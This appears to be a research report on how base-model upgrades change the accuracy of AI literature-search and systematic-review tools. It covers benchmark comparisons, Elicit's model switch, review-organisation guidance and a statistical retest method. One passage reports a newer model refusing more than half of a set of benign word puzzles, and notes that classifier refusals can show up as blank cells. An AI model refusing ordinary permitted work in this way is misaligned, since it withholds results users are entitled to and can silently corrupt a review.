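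Ai2 also writes that today's general-purpose systems "often cite irrelevant work or invent sources outright". OpenScholar's figures on invented sources come from tests of GPT-4o and Llama models without retrieval in 2024, so they are weak evidence about a 2026 model with a search tool. Ai2 has released OpenScholar's model, index and data, so an outside team could compare it with current models on the original questions.

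### Deep research products and the models inside them

A deep research product searches for several minutes and then writes a long report. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, August 2025) compared two such products with the models their makers sell separately. The ByteDance team turned 100 published survey papers into research requests and collected the products' reports from OpenAI's and Google's websites in July 2025. OpenAI's product ran on o3. The team also gave o3 and other models a Google search tool and a page reader, and limited them to five tool calls per report.

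OpenAI Deep Research and o3 on its own found references about equally well. The survey also cited 38.5% of the references in Deep Research's reports and 29.9% of those in o3's, and each found only about 3% of the survey's references. The statements in their reports were very different.

| | Cited statements per report | Share that match the source | Uncited statements per report | Share that are accurate |
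|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 88.2 | 78.87% | 38.9 | 95.83% |
| o3 with search tools | 16.2 | 31.43% | 11.5 | 82.22% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 96.2 | 72.94% | 49.6 | 92.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search tools | 6.6 | 59.24% | 9.4 | 96.08% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with search tools | 14.9 | 73.67% | 17.1 | 92.64% |

Li and colleagues infer that Deep Research adds a separate writing module to o3, but they compared only the outputs and couldn't observe such a module. The module might be a structured pipeline or the result of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the model, so any gain from it would count toward the model, while a gain from a pipeline would count toward retrieval.

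The cap on tool calls, which applied to o3 but not to Deep Research, could be a simpler explanation for much of the difference. One of o3's five calls had to be a search, so it could have opened at most four pages if each call opened one. Yet it cited an average of 12 sources per report, so it must have written about most of them from search snippets or memory. Statements written that way are much less likely to match the cited page.

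Claude Sonnet 4's result is another reason for doubt. It reached 73.67% under the same cap with no product around it, so a model doesn't need a separate writing module to cite accurately. It also cited fewer sources, under seven per report. In the simple set-up, Claude's match rate was 42 points higher than o3's, while the two finished products differed by only six points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far ahead of o3 in the simple set-up, but Google's product was slightly behind OpenAI's.

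A match rate also doesn't measure how much a report contains. OpenAI Deep Research wrote about 70 supported statements per report, and Claude wrote about 11. Deep Research had a better match rate than o3, but its reports were so much longer that they contained more cited statements that didn't match their sources, about 19 per report compared with o3's 11.

OpenAI's Deep Research did less well in *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested systems on writing the related-work section for each of 63 recent papers. It was strong on completeness compared with the other systems, although it included only 39% of the essential facts in the human-written sections. It did poorly on measures of support, where DeepScholar-base, a fairly simple pipeline that Patel and colleagues built and ran on GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, scored up to 6.3 times as high.

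The two benchmarks define support differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. ReportBench's match rate covers only cited statements. One of Patel's two measures is the share of *all* claims that are fully supported by their sources, so uncited claims lower it. If ReportBench counted uncited statements as unsupported, OpenAI Deep Research's match rate would fall from 79% to 55%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 74% to 34%.

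Patel's team also ran DeepScholar-base, OpenScholar, another research system called STORM and a plain search agent on the same open model, Llama 4 Scout. DeepScholar-base consistently did better than the others. Because all four used the same model, its advantage came from the pipeline, though not necessarily from retrieval alone.

### Elicit's move from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5

Companies rarely publish comparisons of old and new models in their own products. Elicit did so in November 2025, two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. For report writing, it compared Opus 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, until then the best model for that task.

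| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-supported claims | 54% | 62% |
| Poorly supported claims | 40% | 31% |
| Claims per report | – | About 20% fewer |

The last row changes how to read the first two, because Opus wrote about 80 claims for every 100 that Sonnet wrote. Roughly 54 of Sonnet's claims were well supported and 40 poorly supported, compared with 50 and 25 for Opus. Opus therefore wrote slightly fewer well-supported claims, and it scored higher because it left out poorly supported ones. This helps anyone who has to check the claims. But Elicit didn't test whether Sonnet would have done as well if told to write less, which would have taken only a small change to the prompt.

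Elicit's staff also compared five pairs of reports by hand. They found no dramatic differences between the two models, although Sonnet wrote longer reports with more commentary. Commentary tends to go beyond what is in any one paper, so it may account for some of Sonnet's poorly supported claims. In this small sample, the upgrade improved the support for claims without changing the reports' conclusions.

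The post doesn't give the number of reports or claims, the definition of "well-supported" or the grading method. If claims were independent, a test would need about 600 from each model to distinguish 54% from 62% reliably. It would need more in practice, because claims in one report rely on the same papers. The 62% also can't be compared with scores from other tests, such as Elicit's 85.5 in AstaBench, where support is only part of the total and the grading rules are different.

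For data extraction, Elicit compared Opus with Gemini 3 Pro but gave no figure for Sonnet, so the test doesn't show how much its customers gained from Opus. Opus led Gemini by seven points in accuracy and by five points, 76% to 71%, on Elicit's combined measure of accurate, supported and direct answers. Elicit left Gemini out of the report-writing test because Sonnet had won 75% of direct comparisons with it and Gemini took six times as long. Elicit told customers that it had also tested GPT-5, but published no scores for it.

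Elicit's new prose style, introduced that week, replaced bullet points and counts of studies, according to its launch email. A narrative sentence may combine several papers, so it can be harder to check against a table than a count such as "seven of nine trials". A comparison of Elicit reports from early November and December would therefore reflect the effects of both the new style and Opus.

### Perplexity and Consensus

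Several of these tests include Perplexity, but never with two different models on the same questions. In 2024, Skarlinski's team ran Perplexity Pro with GPT-4o on all 248 LitQA2 questions. It did worse than PaperQA2 but better than leading models without retrieval. On OpenScholar's computer science questions the same year, Perplexity Pro scored 40.0 for correctness, five points below GPT-4o without retrieval. Asai and colleagues don't name the model Perplexity Pro used in that test.

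The two results are compatible because the tests measure different qualities. Each LitQA2 question can be answered with one fact, which a quick search may find. Longer answers that cover many key points score higher on OpenScholar's test, and Perplexity's answers are short. Asai's team also found that language models are good at supplying the general background that experts often listed, which helps models that answer without retrieval.

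Perplexity's deep research system later scored 67.3 on ScholarQA-CS2, but the product, the questions and the grading had all changed by then. The rise from 40.0 therefore does not measure the effect of newer models. None of these tests compared Perplexity's own Sonar models with the outside models it offers.

None of the tests in this section included Consensus. Consensus's own early tests of GPT-5 covered tool calling and planning, so they do not show whether the model reads the retrieved papers correctly.

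Perplexity would be the easier of the two for an outsider to test because paying users can choose the model. A researcher could ask the same 100 questions with an old and a new model on the same day and have experts grade the answers for correctness, completeness and support. The researcher would also need to save each answer's sources, since the new model might write different queries and find different papers. Comparing the sources would help show whether better answers came from better searching or better writing.

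## When an upgrade goes unnoticed or makes a tool worse

A new base model can score higher than its predecessor on most published tests and still make a literature-search tool less accurate, and users often cannot tell that anything has changed.

### How a better model can lower accuracy

A prompt's success can depend on the quirks of one model. *Exploring the Use of a Large Language Model for Data Extraction* (Schmidt, Hair and colleagues, 2024) describes using GPT-4 to extract facts from research abstracts over three days at a hackathon in December 2023. Adding the word "complete" to a request for a study's outcomes sometimes made a significant difference. A prompt about participants worked well near the top of the list of prompts but often returned nothing further down. GPT-4 also did much better when the team labelled a field "n_participants" instead of "study_size". The team found these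 quirks by trial and error, and a later model may not share them.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it warned that old prompts can produce unexpected results. Earlier models interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement, whereas Opus 4.7 takes them literally. Suppose a screening prompt for the lithium review tells the model to exclude any study that doesn't report the dose, which many abstracts leave out. An older model might have ignored the instruction whenever the rest of the abstract looked relevant, so the makers would have seen good recall and never discovered the flaw in their prompt. A model that followed the instruction literally would reject those trials. The prompt takes only a minute to rewrite once someone notices the problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, quotes a user who found the model too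 literal at first and, after changing the prompt, much better than Opus 4.6 "on all fronts".

The new model may also search less. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) says that Opus 4.7 calls tools less often, reasons more and starts fewer subagents (extra copies of the model that each take part of a job). The guide is for programmers, but the same changes could affect a literature agent. In BrowseComp-Plus, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B answered far more questions when it ran 24 searches than when it ran two. An agent that drops from 12 searches to six could miss papers unless its makers tell it when to keep going. Similarly, Ai2 guesses that GPT-5 didn't help its specialised agents because they use tools differently from how OpenAI trained the model to use them.

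An upgrade can also reduce how much text fits within a fixed token limit. Tokens are the words or fragments of words that models read, and Anthropic changed how Opus 4.7 divides text into them, so the same passage takes up to 35% more tokens. A pipeline that adds passages to the prompt until it reaches that limit could fit about a quarter fewer, and the model would write its answer from less evidence.

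A new model may also refuse requests that the old one accepted. Mowshowitz reports a test by Lech Mazur in which Opus 4.7 refused more than half of a set of word puzzles. On the puzzles it answered, it scored 90.9%, compared with 94.7% for Opus 4.6. Refusals could matter more for reviews of infectious diseases or toxins. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Opus 5.5 runs a biology safety classifier, a program that can decline a request, in addition to the one for cybersecurity. A declined request still returns the web's standard success code, and a separate field marks the refusal. If a tool checks only the code, a refused extraction could appear as a blank cell, as though the paper didn't report the fact.

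### Did Opus 4.7 get worse at research?

When a newer model's published score is lower, the cause may be a change in the test rather than a worse model. In a correction to its Opus 4.6 system card (the report on a model's tests that comes with its release), Anthropic gives that model a best single-agent score of 83.73% on BrowseComp, the live-web test behind BrowseComp-Plus. The later system card for Opus 4.8 gives Opus 4.7 a score of 79.8%, about four points lower. Between the two scores, Anthropic blocked more web pages that might leak answers, changed when the software condenses a long session, and had every model decide for itself how much to reason. Because of these changes, the scores can't establish that Opus 4.7 searches worse than Opus 4.6.

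DeepSearchQA, a set of 900 prompts that ask for exhaustive lists, is closer to literature searching. Mowshowitz saw a small regression in the scores Anthropic published when it launched Opus 4.7. Anthropic later reran the test for its Opus 4.8 card, using the same settings for every model. Opus 4.6 scored 88.7% and Opus 4.7 scored 89.4%, each plus or minus 1.8 points.

One drop is too large to explain as noise. Mowshowitz reports that the score on MRCR, which tests whether a model can find the right item in a very long text, fell from 91.9% with Opus 4.6 to 59.2% with Opus 4.7. He believes Opus 4.6 did so well because it had a very large thinking budget, which Opus 4.7 doesn't support. Results were better on GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can trace links through a network that fills a very long prompt. Anthropic's scores at a similar length rose from 61.1% to 76.9% on one task and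 slipped from 95.4% to 93.6% on the other. Opus 4.7 is also much better at reading scientific figures, with gains of about 19 and 10 points on two versions of the LAB-Bench FigQA test.

The same upgrade could therefore help a tool that reads numbers off charts and hurt one that puts dozens of full papers into a single prompt. None of these tests used a literature tool's own pipeline, and most of the figures come from Anthropic.

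The clearest case in a literature tool itself is Elicit's switch to "high accuracy" extraction in May 2025. Lagisz and colleagues found that more answers got worse than improved after the switch, though the cause may not have been a new model.

### Changes that users cannot see

Elicit gave Claude Opus 4.5 to paying customers first, and in May 2026 it also made access to its new screening and extraction models depend on the customer's plan. Enterprise customers got the new models, and new Scale subscribers got one trial review with them. Pro customers could use the core review workflow, presumably with the older models. A Pro customer who cited the 97% recall from the May announcement in a methods section would probably have been reporting the accuracy of models they hadn't used.

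One review can also involve several models. Developers who use Opus 5.5 can have Anthropic automatically send a declined request to another Claude model. In a review of anthrax vaccines, one model might screen most of the abstracts and a second might screen the ones that triggered the safety classifier. Both sets of decisions would appear in the same table, and readers couldn't tell them apart unless the tool recorded which model made each one.

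Default settings can change along with the model. When a developer doesn't specify a reasoning effort level, Claude Opus 5 runs at high and Opus 5.5 runs at medium, so upgrading a tool that relies on the default also lowers its effort setting. Anthropic recommends testing the levels again because Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 at any given level.

Accuracy can fall even when the model's name and version stay the same. For 56.5 hours from the evening of 25 August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 gave worse answers to some requests, according to Anthropic notices collected by the software developer Simon Willison. An update to the software that runs Anthropic's models caused the problem, and Anthropic fixed it by reversing the update. A separate bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September. A researcher who screened papers with Opus 4.1 on 26 August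 could have got worse decisions than on 24 August with the same prompt and abstracts.

Complaints that a model has secretly got worse are much more common than confirmed faults. Willison writes that they often turn out to be unfounded, and that Anthropic has said it doesn't alter a released model without changing its version number. Users made similar complaints about Opus 4.6 in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports speculation that Anthropic had weakened the model to save computing power for other projects. Anthropic denied making any changes for that purpose. Changes made for other reasons could still have affected accuracy, but users' impressions can't establish that without a repeated test.

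### Studies of models that no longer run

By the time a study of one of these tools is published, the company may have already replaced the model that was tested. Three of the tests of Elicit published in 2025, by Meliante, Helms Andersen, Bianchi and their respective colleagues, were run in 2024 or earlier. A reader in 2025 could easily have assumed that all three described the current product.

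Of the six independent tests of Elicit discussed so far, five can be dated at least roughly, but none reliably identifies the base model. Lau and Golder name GPT-3, but this is probably wrong. By contrast, ReportBench and TaxoBench both name o3 as the model behind OpenAI's deep research product and say when they ran their tests. Elicit chooses the model for each task itself and didn't name the ones in its May 2026 release, so even careful researchers may be unable to report them.

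A paper can also report the wrong version number. Schmidt's team recorded the dates of its tests and gave the model as "2023-07-01-preview". That looks like the version of Microsoft's interface to the model, and the interface offered several versions of GPT-4. Even with the right version number, the team's results would be hard to repeat exactly. When the team reran the same prompts on the same abstracts, with the randomness setting at zero, all the numbers and yes-or-no answers stayed the same, but only 69% of the text answers did. Another 23% differed slightly, and 7% differed in substance. Anyone who repeats an old test needs to know how much the answers vary without an upgrade.

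The model that grades the reports can also become unavailable, as happened to Ai2. DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks from Perplexity, originally used Gemini 3 Pro as its grader. Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available when Anthropic tested Opus 4.8, so Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to grade instead. DRACO's developers had found that changing the grader can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the ranking of systems. A new DRACO score can therefore be 10 points higher than an old one even if the newer system writes no better.

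Model upgrades are a particular problem for systematic reviews because reviews need updating. Elicit cites a count of 8,477 reviews, of which 64.3% have never been updated. Among the rest, the median interval between versions was 57.2 months, which is longer than the time since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. A team that screens papers with a language model today will probably use a different model when it updates its review, and some papers near the borderline will probably get a different decision.

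### What review organisations ask for and what vendors offer

The main guidance is RAISE, short for Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis. People from Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration and a network for automating systematic reviews started it, and more than 30 other authors joined, according to slides from the National Academies. They published a first version in September 2024 and expanded it to three papers in the summer of 2025. An outline by Thomas includes instructions for evaluating a tool, reporting the results and deciding whether it is "validated and appropriate" for a particular review.

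HIFA's *Joint statement on responsible use of artificial intelligence in evidence synthesis* sets out the terms on which Cochrane, Campbell, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence accept AI. Authors must be able to show that AI won't compromise the rigour of their review. A human must oversee it, and the report must fully disclose any AI that makes or suggests judgements. In the four organisations' position statement, Flemyng (2025) adds that authors remain accountable for the content, methods and findings.

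Under these conditions, a team that validated a tool in March and used it in June, after an upgrade, has not demonstrated the rigour of the version it used. Full disclosure would also need to include the model's version and the dates of use, because the same prompt can lead to different decisions with another model. Authors can report the version only if vendors tell them what it is. Cochrane lists two relevant projects, one on acceptable accuracy standards and one on what developers should disclose.

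Vendors have responded by making their processes easier to inspect. Nested Knowledge, which sells review software, concedes in *Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) that transparency standards had lagged behind the use of AI, and it presents its product as meeting the new standards. Alongside its semantic search, Elicit offers keyword searches that it calls "100% reproducible". It also saves a reason and a supporting quotation for each exclusion and links every extracted value to its source.

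A saved keyword query is a good safeguard for the search step because a new base model can't change which papers the query matches. A later run will return more papers as the database grows, but a reviewer can filter those out by date. The query doesn't safeguard screening, where two teams could start with the same 1,000 lithium abstracts and keep different ones because their subscriptions gave them different models. Saved quotations help a reviewer find out why a decision changed, but only if the reviewer looks at that paper again.

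### A test to rerun after each change

A user doesn't need the vendor's cooperation to find out whether an upgrade has affected screening. They can run a fixed set of papers with known correct decisions through the tool, save the results, and repeat the run with the same criteria after each change. The main difficulty is having enough relevant papers in the set.

Suppose recall falls from 97% to 93%, so that the tool now misses seven relevant papers in 100 instead of three. If the user tested the old and new versions on two different sets of papers, each set would need about 460 relevant ones to give an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same papers both times takes fewer, because differences between the papers no longer matter. The number then depends on how many decisions change in each direction:

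n = [1.96 √(L + G) + 0.84 √(L + G − D²)]² / D²

L is the share of relevant papers that only the old version kept, G is the share that only the new version kept, and D is the fall in recall, L − G. If L is 0.05 and G is 0.01, then D is 0.04 and n is (0.480 + 0.203)² / 0.0016, or about 290.

| Lost by the new version | Recovered by the new version | Relevant papers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | about 195 |
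| 5% | 1% | about 290 |
| 6% | 2% | about 390 |

A set of 300 relevant papers is a reasonable target. In the middle case, the old version would keep 291 of them. The new version would miss 15 of those but keep three of the nine that the old one missed, for a total of 279. If the two versions were equally good, a split as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time.

One review rarely has that many relevant papers. The 23 Cochrane reviews in Sanghera's test included only 271 in total, so a user would need to combine about 25 reviews of that size, each with its own criteria. This makes more sense for a university library or a review organisation than for one psychiatrist. With 50 relevant papers, a four-point fall is a net loss of only two papers. The formula gives about a 20% chance of detecting that loss in the middle case, but it is unreliable when so few decisions change. An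 exact test gives about 2.5%. A test with 50 relevant papers would usually detect a fall of about 16 points.

The set should also include a few hundred irrelevant papers. If a new model misses more of the relevant papers, its decisions on the irrelevant ones help show whether it has just become stricter. Running the set twice before an upgrade gives a baseline for how often decisions change by chance. Elicit, for example, gave different answers to identical requests from different accounts. At GPT-5.1's price in the FRIENDS test, screening 600 abstracts would cost about $1.30.

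Published reviews are a convenient source of test papers, but a newer model's training data may contain their lists of included studies. Mowshowitz notes that the training data for Opus 4.6 ended in May 2025 and for Opus 4.7 in January 2026. A review published in autumn 2025 would be too recent for the first model's training data but could be in the second's, which could hide a real fall in accuracy. Some test papers should therefore come from unpublished reviews.

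A scheduled check would probably have missed the 56.5-hour fault in Opus 4.1. To guard against such faults, a team can mix some of its labelled papers into the list it is screening. If the tool rejects several of the labelled papers that it kept the week before, the team can stop and screen that batch again.
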